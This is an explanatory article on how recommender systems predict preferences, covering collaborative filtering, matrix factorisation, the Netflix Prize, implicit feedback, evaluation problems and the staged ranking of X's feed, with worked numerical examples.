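# Recommender systems: how they predict preferences, and what engagement-based ranking does to people and society

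## What is a recommender system, and what does it predict?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting that person's response to each. An item can be a film, a book, a song, a post, a video or an account to follow. Recommender systems fill the rows of the Netflix homepage and the product lists on Amazon, and they choose much of what people see on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, reported in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed on the service, with search accounting for the rest. YouTube wrote in 2021 that its recommendations drive more viewing than channel subscriptions or search.

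Search engines also rank items, but the user's query limits which results make sense. A recommender usually has no query. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that this gives the platform almost complete control over what it shows.

The task is easiest to picture as filling in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Each cell holds that person's response to that item, if there has been one, and almost every cell is empty. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million ratings from half a million users, when it offered about 18,000 titles. The full table would have had nine billion cells, so only about 1% held a rating. Netflix's catalogue was also small compared with a platform that has billions of posts, where nobody sees more than a tiny fraction of them.

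The software fills the empty cells with predictions, a task that *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) called "matrix filling". It then uses a person's row of predictions to decide what to show them and in what order.

### Ratings, behaviour and order

Designers choose what goes into the table's cells. For years Netflix used star ratings from 1 to 5, so it predicted how many stars someone would give a film after watching it. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* describes a table for Prime Video in which a cell contains a one if the customer has seen the film and is otherwise blank. The goal is to fill each blank with the probability that the customer will watch the film.

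These targets can pull apart. Take three films, with invented numbers for one viewer:

| Film | Predicted rating | Predicted chance of watching tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 4.6 stars | 5% |
| Thriller | 3.9 stars | 20% |
| Slapstick comedy | 3.1 stars | 35% |

The documentary ranks first by predicted rating but last by predicted behaviour. Netflix found this pattern in its own data. Its executive Todd Yellin told Variety that users would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but then watch the silly films more often. Netflix had over 10 billion star ratings at one point, yet it decided that behaviour was the more important signal. On its help page, Netflix now says it predicts what a member is "most likely to watch".

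A recommender also has to predict what someone will choose at a particular time. In 2014, a team at Amazon tried to complete the Prime Video table with a neural network, a model that adjusts its internal settings to fit examples. The network did worse than both Amazon's existing method and a plain list of the previous two weeks' most popular rentals. According to Amazon Science, completing the table may give the best overview of a customer's tastes, but on any given evening most people pick a recent release over a neglected classic in their favourite genre. The team then sorted the viewing records by date and trained the network to predict the next two weeks of viewing. This version beat the existing method by two to one.

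Ordering the items is a separate decision from predicting preferences, and the same predictions can produce quite different screens. GroupLens, an early system for recommending articles on the Usenet discussion boards, sent its predicted scores to several reading programs. One program kept the articles in order of arrival and showed the score in an extra column. Another moved the discussions with the highest predicted scores to the top. Netflix's homepage in 2015 had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe an algorithm that chose the rows for variety as well as relevance, because members' moods change and households share accounts. Ranking also changes which errors matter, since a viewer won't notice a bad prediction for the film ranked 9,000th. Netflix therefore judged the algorithm behind its "Top Picks" row only by the top of the ranking it produced.

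### Explicit and implicit feedback

The filled cells come from explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is what people say about an item when asked or invited, such as a star rating or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour read as a sign of preference, such as a click, a purchase or time spent watching. The "like" button is harder to classify. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) counts a like as explicit, since people press the button on purpose to express approval, but platforms typically combine likes with clicks and viewing time.

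Over about two decades, the large platforms came to rely mostly on implicit rather than explicit feedback, in large part because there is so much more of it. Rating takes effort and mostly benefits other people. Resnick and colleagues argued in 1994 that everyone therefore has an incentive to wait for someone else's ratings, and they expected people to produce too few. Recording behaviour takes no extra effort from the user. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos. YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on watches instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches.

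The ratings users did give were often uninformative. YouTube's 2009 post *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* observed that people mostly rated videos they loved and ignored the rest. According to eWeek, YouTube later said that more than 90% of videos had a five-star ranking, and it replaced the stars with thumbs. Netflix eventually did the same. Its announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, reported that ratings activity rose by 200% in tests of the new buttons, so ratings had been scarce partly because of how companies asked for them.

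The speed of feedback also mattered. When Netflix mailed DVDs, a star rating was its main evidence that a member had watched one. Streaming let it record what each member watched, when and on which device, as well as which recommendations they saw but didn't choose. TikTok can treat each swipe as feedback and use it to choose the next video.

Engagement is also more directly connected to income than star ratings are. Netflix earns its revenue from subscriptions, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that the time members spent viewing was strongly correlated with whether they kept paying. They estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year. On a platform that sells advertising, users who stay longer and come back more often see more adverts.

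Implicit feedback is ambiguous, which is a serious weakness. A click may be an accident, and a purchase may be a gift. An empty cell doesn't mean dislike, because the person may never have seen the item, so the data contain few clear signs of dislike. YouTube ran into this problem when it based recommendations on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared the click-based system to recommending a television programme because many people had flicked past it, and announced that time watched would count for more. YouTube made the change in 2012 and says views immediately fell by 20%.

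Watch time is ambiguous too. YouTube later acknowledged that people sometimes regret what they stay up late watching, and it began asking a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Since few people answer, it trained a model to predict the answers everyone else would have given. Explicit feedback is therefore still used, partly as something to predict. Implicit feedback can also be deliberate, which blurs the distinction between the two kinds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who manage their clicks and other behaviour to steer what a feed will show them.

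### From GroupLens to the algorithmic feed

*RecSys 20×20* (2026), a guide to milestones in the field, starts with Grundy, a program that Elaine Rich described in 1979. Grundy used a little information about a reader to match them to one of several stereotypes, then suggested novels based on that stereotype.

GroupLens, introduced in 1994, did not use the stereotypes. Usenet then had more than 8,000 newsgroups, and almost everyone complained about the amount of rubbish in them. GroupLens asked readers to rate articles from 1 to 5 and predicted each reader's rating of a new article from other readers' ratings, giving more weight to people who had agreed with that reader before. This method, called collaborative filtering, predicts one person's response to an item from many other people's responses and does not require information about the item's content. Miller, Riedl and Konstan tested an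 enhanced version in a seven-week trial with 250 users and over 20,000 articles.

Two details of the 1994 paper look prescient now. The software already recorded how many seconds people spent on each article, although it didn't use this to make predictions. Resnick and colleagues also wondered whether readers who saw only what similar people liked might split into "many small tribes", isolated from one another. They thought some splitting was inevitable and even desirable, given the quantity of news, but they didn't know whether the groups would stay open to each other.

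Amazon brought collaborative filtering to shopping in the late 1990s. Finding the customers most similar to each visitor took too much computation for a site of its size, so its engineers compared products instead. Their item-to-item method treats product B as related to product A if people who buy A are more likely to buy B than the average customer is. If they had only counted joint purchases, they would have recommended bestsellers such as Harry Potter to everyone. Most products have few buyers, so the company could recompute the full list of related products every day. Netflix had recommendations by 2000, and in 2006 it offered $1 million to anyone who could cut the error of its rating predictions by 10%. More than 20,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, and for some years it made predicting star ratings the field's best-known problem.

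Social media platforms adopted recommender systems fairly late. YouTube's homepage at first showed everyone the most popular videos, and the company began building personal recommendations in 2008. By 2010 Facebook was ordering posts with a formula its engineers had written by hand, which it later replaced with machine learning. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, went furthest, with a main feed that needs no network of friends or followed accounts. It relies on signals such as watching time, replays, shares and likes, so a person with no followers can reach millions of viewers.

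### Engagement and the chronological feed

Engagement means the measured interactions and time that people give to a platform's items. Narayanan defines it as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. He explains that it appeals to engineers because users respond or don't respond to every post, which helps an algorithm decide what to show someone right now. A company may care about advertising revenue or whether people are happy with the service, but neither goal helps with that decision. Engagement-based ranking orders items mainly by how much the system predicts the viewer will engage with each one.

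Experiments usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, without predicting anything. Facebook and Twitter began this way. People rarely reach the end of their feeds, so even a chronological feed favours accounts that post often and posts published shortly before someone opens the app. Instagram has said that its users were missing 70% of posts by 2016, before it introduced ranking. Moving a person from a ranked feed to a chronological one may also change the pool of posts as well as their order, since many ranked feeds include accounts the person doesn't follow. Researchers who find a difference can't always tell which change caused it.

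### What different kinds of study can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a feed, so a difference between the groups that is too big to be luck is an effect of the feed. Companies run these experiments constantly and call them A/B tests. Netflix's tests typically ran for two to six months, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that, if half the members in a test kept their subscriptions, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points in retention would take about two million members per group. An outside researcher with a few thousand volunteers will miss effects of that size. Experiments also miss harms that spread beyond the test group. If a feed makes public debate worse, the comparison group is exposed to the same debate, and Narayanan argues that no A/B test of individual users could detect this, however long it ran.

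An algorithmic audit tests a deployed system from outside, using automated accounts or real users' feeds, and can establish what the system shows under given conditions. Automated accounts have no opinions or moods, so they can't reveal how the material affects people. An audit can also include an experiment. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meager and inadequate* used a randomised experiment on volunteers' real YouTube recommendations to test whether the site's controls changed them. An observational study records what people do without intervening, for example by comparing the mood of heavy and light users. Such studies can follow large numbers of people for years, but it is hard to tell from them whether an app makes people unhappy or unhappy people use it more.

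Researchers measure mood, political warmth and knowledge on different scales, so they often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. They usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of a group to ahead of about 58% of it.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that Netflix's interests nearly match its customers', because members pay a monthly fee and can easily cancel, so revenue depends on the value they get. The argument is weaker for a company that sells advertising, because it earns money from people's attention whether or not they are glad they gave it. The argument also leaves out the people who make the items and those who never open the app but are affected by it. Better predictions of behaviour are clearly worth money to the company that makes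 them, but that leaves open who else benefits.

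## How does a system predict a rating that has not been given?

Suppose a streaming service wants to predict how many stars a viewer named Maya would give a film she hasn't seen. If it knows nothing about her or the film, a sensible guess is the average of all its ratings, which was about 3.6 stars in the Netflix Prize data. Collaborative filtering improves on that guess by using other people's ratings.

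### Averages and offsets

Some people rate more harshly than others, and some films are better liked. An offset is a correction for one of these tendencies. If Maya usually rates films 0.3 stars below average and this film usually gets 0.5 stars above average, the prediction is 3.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.8 stars. As a formula:

predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ

Here μ is the overall average, bᵤ is the user's offset and bᵢ is the item's. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) points out that these offsets explain much of the variation in ratings.

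Maya's average rating may be low because she is a harsh critic or because she has mostly rated bad films, so the average alone may misstate her offset. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, got slightly better predictions by fitting the user and film offsets together than by averaging each person's and each film's ratings.

Offsets can't personalise a list, though. Maya's offset lowers her predicted rating for every film by the same 0.3 stars, so she would get the same ranking as everyone else.

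### Neighbourhood methods

Neighbourhood methods personalise predictions by looking for people with similar ratings, as GroupLens did in 1994. They "used to dominate the field", according to Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*. Here is a small invented example:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | New film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

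All three people average 3 stars on films A to C. Let x be the gap between Ana's rating of a film and her average, and let y be the same gap for another viewer. A common measure of similarity is the correlation between them:

similarity = Σxy ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²)

Σ means the sum over the films both people have rated. The result ranges from 1, when their gaps rise and fall together perfectly, to −1, when they are exactly opposed. Ana's gaps are 2, 0 and −2, and Ben's are 1, 1 and −2, so their similarity is (2 + 0 + 4) ÷ √(8 × 6) = 0.87. The same calculation for Ana and Carla gives −0.87.

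To predict Ana's rating of the new film, the system weights each neighbour's gap by similarity, averages the results and adds Ana's own average. Ben liked the film 2 stars more than his average and Carla liked it 1 star less than hers:

3 + (0.87 × 2 + (−0.87) × (−1)) ÷ (0.87 + 0.87) = 4.5 stars

Carla's low rating raises the prediction, because she and Ana usually disagree.

An item-based version compares columns instead of rows. To predict Ana's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, it finds the films whose ratings most resemble that film's and checks how she rated them. Koren and colleagues suggest these films might include war films, other Spielberg films and other Tom Hanks films.

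Both versions depend on overlapping ratings. A correlation based on three films could easily be due to chance, so systems often reduce similarity scores that are based on few shared ratings. Many people in the Netflix data had rated fewer than five films. If two people have no rated films in common, the formula can't compare them, even if their tastes are identical.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation avoids the overlap problem by giving each user and each item a short list of numbers, called factors. An item's factors describe how much of certain qualities it has, and a user's factors describe how much that person likes those qualities. The software searches for the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, so the designers don't choose the qualities themselves.

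When Koren and colleagues applied this to the Netflix data, the first factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were close together on these two factors, but a third separated them.

The full prediction adds a term for the match between user and item:

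predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ·qᵢ

The user's factors are pᵤ and the item's are qᵢ. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. (Community Notes, the system on X that attaches context to posts, uses a version of this formula to find notes that people with opposing views both rate as helpful.)

Say Maya's factors are (0.8, −0.4) and the film's are (0.5, 0.6). She likes the first quality and mildly dislikes the second, and the film has some of both. Their match is 0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × 0.6 = 0.16, which raises the prediction from 3.8 to 3.96 stars.

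The method also compresses the table. With 100 factors for each of Netflix's 480,189 users and 17,770 films, the software would need to store only about 50 million factors to predict the rating in any of the table's billions of cells.

### Learning the numbers

Training means choosing offsets and factors that make this total as small as possible:

Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − μ − bᵤ − bᵢ − pᵤ·qᵢ)² + λ(bᵤ² + bᵢ² + |pᵤ|² + |qᵢ|²) ]

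The sum covers only the known ratings, rᵤᵢ. Its first part is the squared error of each prediction. The second is a penalty on large factors, called regularisation, where |pᵤ|² is the sum of the squares of the user's factors. Without a penalty, the software could use 100 factors to match someone's three ratings perfectly and still predict their fourth badly. The penalty keeps factors close to zero unless moving them reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Designers usually set the penalty's strength, λ, by trying several values and checking which best predicts ratings they have held back.

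A popular way to reduce the total is stochastic gradient descent. The software takes one known rating, calculates the error e (the true rating minus the prediction), and adjusts each number slightly:

- bᵤ ← bᵤ + γ(e − λbᵤ)
- bᵢ ← bᵢ + γ(e − λbᵢ)
- pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ(e·qᵢ − λpᵤ)
- qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(e·pᵤ − λqᵢ)

The step size γ controls how far the numbers move. Suppose Maya watches the film and gives it 5 stars, so the error is 5 − 3.96 = 1.04. With a step of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.02, her offset becomes −0.3 + 0.1 × (1.04 + 0.006) = −0.195. Her first factor becomes 0.8 + 0.1 × (1.04 × 0.5 − 0.016) = 0.850. The other numbers change in the same way:

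| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's offset | −0.3 | −0.195 |
| Film's offset | 0.5 | 0.603 |
| Maya's factors | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.850, −0.337) |
| Film's factors | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.582, 0.557) |
| Prediction | 3.96 | 4.32 |

Maya might be less harsh than she seemed, the film might be better, or the two might suit each other unusually well. One rating isn't enough to tell which, so the update changes all the numbers a little, and other ratings correct them as the software goes through the data repeatedly. Changing the film's numbers also changes its predicted rating for everyone else, which is one reason real systems usually make smaller changes.

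Earlier systems filled the empty cells with guesses before factorising the table, which was slow and could distort the data. Brandyn Webb, who competed for the Netflix Prize under the name Simon Funk, published a simple method that ignored the empty cells, and other contestants built on it.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix judged entries in its contest by root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars give an RMSE of 1.22, although the average error is 1 star.

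Netflix withheld about 2.8 million ratings, mostly recent ones. It published each team's score on half of them and used the other half to decide the winner, so that teams couldn't win by tuning their models to the leaderboard. Its own system, Cinematch, had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the half that decided the winner, so a 10% improvement meant reaching 0.8572.

Feuerverger and colleagues collected the scores of many methods, including these:

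| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Overall average | 1.1296 |
| Each film's average | 1.0528 |
| Average plus user and film offsets | 0.9841 |
| Cinematch | 0.9525 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.9174 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.9167 |
| Factorisation with time and implicit feedback | 0.8799 |
| Winning ensemble | 0.8567 |

The scores come from different sets of held-back ratings, and the choice of set alone could shift a score by about 0.007. The tiny gap between nearest neighbours and basic factorisation is therefore weak evidence that either method predicts better. Factorisation's bigger advantage was that contestants could easily extend it, for example by adding the dates of ratings.

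BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, an alliance of three teams, submitted the winning entry on 26 July 2009. A rival alliance, The Ensemble, matched its RMSE of 0.8567 twenty minutes later, but the prize went to the earlier entry. Almost three years of work by thousands of people had lowered the RMSE by slightly less than a tenth of a star. Netflix planned a second contest but cancelled it after researchers showed that users might be identifiable from the supposedly anonymous ratings.

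Both finalists were ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. Different models make different mistakes, so some of the mistakes cancel out. Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, an account of Netflix's methods written from inside the company, gives an example from the contest's first year. Matrix factorisation had an error of 0.8914 and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, had an error of 0.8990, but a weighted blend of the two had an error of about 0.88. The contest rewarded any reduction in error, however complicated the system, so teams kept adding models, and the final entry blended hundreds.

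Netflix used those two first-year models, and both were still running in 2013. Its engineers had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to take in new ratings as they arrived. The company also tested some of the new methods from the winning ensemble, but Amatriain writes that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". By then Netflix had also moved from predicting ratings alone to personalising the whole service.

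### The ratings people don't give

A contest like this tests predictions only on ratings that people chose to give. People mostly watch films they expect to like, and they may be more likely to rate films they feel strongly about. Ratings are "missing not at random" when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested whether people's liking for a song affects whether they rate it, using Yahoo!'s LaunchCast internet radio service. In 2006 they asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same people had given during normal use. Four- and five-star ratings were much less common for the random songs. About 65% of listeners also said that how much they liked a song affected whether they rated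 it.

From a sample of 400 listeners, Marlin and colleagues estimated that a song had a 22.5% chance of being rated if the listener would give it five stars, but only a 1.4% chance if they would give it one star. If a listener would give five stars to 100 songs and one star to 500, the service would record, on average, about 22 five-star ratings and 7 one-star ratings. The listener would then appear to love about three songs for every one they hate.

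This bias can make predictions much less accurate. On randomly chosen songs, a standard model that ignored the bias was wrong by 1.21 stars on average, compared with 0.71 for a model that allowed for it. But the second model needed estimates of how likely people were to rate songs they liked or disliked, and the researchers got these from a random sample of ratings, which most companies don't have. When the model adjusted those estimates during training, it still beat the standard model, but its error was well above 0.71.

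Testing a system only on ratings people volunteered can hide errors in its other predictions. Making the standard model more complex improved its fit to volunteered ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for randomly chosen songs. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) later compared several methods on both kinds of Yahoo! ratings. All had lower errors on the ratings of random songs, even with far fewer ratings to learn from. But each method was trained and tested on the same kind of rating, so the comparison didn't measure how well a system trained on volunteered ratings would predict the rest of the catalogue.

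### Noise, drift and cold start

People's ratings are imprecise, since someone may rate the same film differently on another day. No system can predict this variation, so it limits how low the prediction error can go. Amatriain notes that the limit was fairly close to the Netflix Prize target, which may explain why the last small improvements took so much effort. The amount of variation depends on the setting. In the LaunchCast study, about 1,700 ratings were for songs the same listener had already rated, and the two scores usually agreed well.

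Ratings also change over time. The average on Netflix rose noticeably from early 2004, and Feuerverger and colleagues say nobody knows why. Someone who used to give an average film 4 stars may start giving 3, or a different member of the household may take over the account. A fan of psychological thrillers may come to prefer crime dramas. To account for such changes, Koren and colleagues let the user's offset, the film's offset and the user's factors vary over time, but kept each film's factors fixed.

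New users and items cause a different problem, called cold start. If Maya has just joined, the penalty keeps her offset and factors at zero, so her predicted rating for each film is just μ + bᵢ, and she gets the same list as every other new member. A new film has no offset or factors either, so a given user's predicted rating is the same for every new film.

A system can predict ratings for a new item by using information about the item itself. The internet radio service Pandora had trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, so it could recommend a song before anyone had listened to it. A system can also use a new member's age, location or browsing history. Such information matters less once there are plenty of ratings. None of the top Netflix Prize teams used outside data such as film databases, and Feuerverger and colleagues suggest that the ratings already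 contained most of what those data could have added. Even in the Netflix data, some films had far more ratings than others. Almost half the users had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while one film had only three ratings.

### Learning from what people watched

Platforms that rely on implicit feedback need a different version of factorisation, because people don't necessarily dislike the films they haven't watched. If the software trained only on films people had watched, it could fit the data perfectly by predicting that everyone would watch everything.

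The standard solution treats absence as weak evidence of dislike. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, describe a widely used version that gives each user and item a score ŷ = pᵤ·qᵢ and minimises:

Σ(ŷ − 1)² over watched pairs + α Σŷ² over all pairs + a penalty on large factors

The first part pulls the scores of watched films towards 1. The second pulls every score towards 0, but usually much more gently, because α is usually less than 1. Suppose α = 0.1. A film Maya watched that the model scores 0.3 adds about 0.50 to the total. A film she didn't watch that the model scores 0.7 is just as far from its target of 0, but adds only 0.049. An unwatched film can therefore keep a high score when its factors match Maya's, and the system recommends those films to her.

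The second sum covers every cell in the table, so updating the numbers one cell at a time would take far too long. Instead, the software holds the item factors fixed and solves for the best user factors, then does the reverse, and repeats. With a mathematical shortcut, the computing time doesn't depend on the number of empty cells. Designers can also give more weight to stronger evidence. Koren and colleagues suggest using how long someone watched a show or how often they bought a product, since people are more likely to repeat something they like.

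### Why a low error may not give a good top ten

The error formula treats a half-star mistake the same way whether it moves a film to the top of the list or makes no difference to the order. In this invented example, model X has half the error of model Y but recommends the wrong film:

| | True rating | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Film B | 4 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Film C | 3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
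| RMSE | | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Top recommendation | | Film B | Film A |

Model Y underrates every film by a star, but puts them in the right order.

Researchers therefore also use measures that score the list itself. To calculate recall, one of the simplest, they hide some of the items a person chose, ask the system for its top ten, and measure the share of hidden items in that list. If they hide five films and two of them make the list, Recall@10 is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Recall is flawed too, because a recommended film that the person would have loved but never came across counts as a mistake.

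A system that recommends ten films from thousands picks the ones with the highest predicted ratings, and some of those predictions will be high because the model has overestimated the rating. A low average error on films people chose to rate does little to prevent this.

Netflix came to use the predicted rating as one input to its ranking. The simplest formula Amatriain describes is a weighted sum of a film's popularity and its predicted rating, with the weights learned from members' past behaviour. Ranking by popularity alone is a strong starting point, since people often watch what most others are watching, but it gives everyone the same list.

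### Newer methods against well-tuned old ones

Since the Netflix Prize, researchers have proposed many neural networks for recommendation and usually reported that they beat matrix factorisation. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) checked five years of such claims on MovieLens 10M, a standard set of ten million film ratings. Other researchers had reported an RMSE of 0.8197 for a form of factorisation that averages over many plausible sets of factors. With careful tuning, the same method reached 0.7633, about the same as the best newer method (0.7634). Adding viewing history and the dates of ratings, both ideas from the Netflix Prize, lowered the RMSE to 0.7485.

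Rendle and colleagues blame incentives. Researchers get little credit for publishing a better score for an old method, whereas Netflix Prize contestants gained from improving one. They accept that the newer methods might also improve with more tuning.

Implicit-feedback factorisation had also been underrated. When Rendle and colleagues tuned it by hand on four benchmarks where it had previously done badly, it beat every other method's published results on at least half of the measures. A common mistake had been to use too few factors. On one dataset the best setting was 2,000 factors, although the average user had given only 73 ratings.

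Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined neural models designed to infer what a user is trying to do. They could get the code running for only five of the 13 papers they selected. For each of those five models, at least one simple, well-tuned method performed better. The simple methods were based on neighbours, graphs or linear formulas, and none used factorisation. On Amazon book data, the paper introducing one of the models had reported a Recall@20 of 0.039, while a basic item-neighbour method scored 0.056.

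Recent results are mixed on whether more complex methods outperform simpler ones. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that a simple linear model, which predicts each item from the others a person has used, beat every published result on its benchmark, including a neural network's. The benchmark had many near-duplicate items, which favours methods that compare items directly. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), factorisation was still the best standard method for predicting ratings, but systems that summarise each user's tastes in ordinary language were highly competitive at ranking. *Diffusion Language Model for Recommendation* (2026) reports that recommenders built on language models outperform traditional collaborative filtering. It also introduces one of the models it tests, so the methods it compares may not have been tuned equally carefully.

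Even the studies that check published results rely on a limited set of datasets and measures. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) found this in a review of the 51 papers accepted since 2020 by a conference track set up to encourage reproducible research.

The evidence gives little reason to expect a neural network to beat a well-tuned simple method when both have only a table of who rated or used what. Extra information can matter more than the choice of model. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, a linear model already had the leading score, and adding text about the items improved on it. Viewing dates had similarly helped Amazon's Prime Video network.

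## How does a social media feed turn predictions into a ranking?

When someone opens a social media app, the platform has about a second to choose a few dozen posts from what may be hundreds of millions of recent ones, far more than the few thousand titles Netflix ranks for each member. Running its most accurate model on every post would take far too long, so the platform narrows them down in stages. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) describes three: collecting candidate posts from several sources, ranking them with a machine-learning model, and applying filters, for example to remove posts from accounts the user has blocked.

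X (Twitter until 2023) has published more of its ranking code than its large rivals. In August 2026 it released the weights behind its "For You" feed and much of the surrounding code, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the code with the help of AI, traces what happens when someone opens the app.

### Gathering candidates

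Suppose Maya also uses X. When she opens it, the software collects a few thousand posts from several sources at the same time. One source keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts she follows. Another searches the rest of the platform for posts she might respond to.

The usual method for this wider search is two-tower retrieval. One neural network, the user tower, turns Maya's history into a list of numbers. A second network, the item tower, turns each post into a list of the same length. As in matrix factorisation, multiplying the two lists gives a score for the match. The platform can compute the posts' lists in advance and store them in an index that groups similar lists. When Maya opens her feed, the software computes only her list and searches the parts of the index most likely to hold good matches. The item tower can work from a post's text and author, so it can produce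 a list for a new post before anyone has responded to it.

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, describe how YouTube trained such a system. The towers learn from pairs of a user and a video that the user watched, and training raises this probability for each pair:

P(video | user) = exp(u·v) ÷ Σ exp(u·v′)

Here u is the user's list and v is the list for the watched video. The sum covers every video v′ that the user could have watched. Summing over millions of videos would be slow, so the software uses only the other videos in the same batch of training examples. Popular videos turn up in these batches more often, so training would push their scores down too far. To correct for this, YouTube's engineers subtracted the logarithm of each video's estimated frequency from its score during training.

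The towers process Maya and the post separately, so they can miss details that matter only in combination. The slower model in the next stage can process both together, but it can't rank a good post that retrieval missed.

### Predicting each response

The ranking model estimates how likely Maya is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, mute its author, or report it. X's model makes dozens of such predictions for each post and also estimates how many seconds she will spend looking at it.

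The model learns from records of past feeds. For each post that someone saw, the records show whether they replied (y = 1) or didn't (y = 0). If p is the predicted probability of a reply, training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the model predicts a 3% chance that a person will reply to a post. The penalty is 3.5 if the person replies and only 0.03 if they don't. The average penalty is smallest when people reply to 3% of the posts given a 3% chance. That accuracy matters because the next step adds different predictions together. If the model mistakenly doubled every reply probability, the feed would change just as it would if the company decided to count replies twice as much.

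### The value model

To sort the posts, the platform combines several predicted responses to each one into a single number, using a formula called the value model. Most published versions are weighted sums, which multiply the probability of each response by a weight and add the results.

Take two posts and illustrative weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report:

| | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of report | Score |
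|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.29 |

Post B ranks first, although Maya is less likely to like it than post A and five times as likely to report it. If a reply has a weight of only 1, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.02, so the order reverses. At a weight of 5, the two posts tie. The predictions about Maya are the same in every case, so the order depends on the weights, which people at the company choose.

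A leaked TikTok document contained a similar formula, and Ben Smith published a simplified version in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (The New York Times, 2021). The formula multiplied the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, along with the expected playing time, by separate weights and added the results. According to the document, TikTok's ultimate goal was to add daily active users, and it pursued that goal through retention and time spent.

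JOPR explains that the weights in X's ranking code multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. The August 2026 code gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, and a false claim soon spread that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be huge to make any difference. In the example above, a report's weight is 100 times a like's, but the chance of a report lowers post B's score by only 0.05.

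### Spacing and filtering

X then adjusts the scores. It multiplies the score of any post from an account Maya doesn't follow by 0.75. It also prevents one busy author from filling her feed. If n posts by the same author already rank higher, the multiplier for the next one is:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

The author's first post therefore keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. In the example, the discount for authors Maya doesn't follow would lower post B's score from 0.29 to 0.22, which is still higher than post A's. If Maya followed the author but post B was that author's second post, its score would fall to 0.18, below post A's.

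Another step increases variety by penalising posts that are too similar to one another. The software can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th place. Without this boost, the system might never gather data on how people respond to new authors.

X selects 50 posts to show 35, because some will fail a final check for spam, abuse and other problems. The check is stricter for posts from accounts Maya doesn't follow. A check strict enough to catch nearly all spam also flags some innocent posts, and hiding a stranger's post by mistake matters less than hiding one from someone she chose to follow. Finally, the software inserts adverts and may reorder posts so that the adverts appear next to suitable ones. If Maya refreshes within three minutes, the software can reuse the posts it has already scored.

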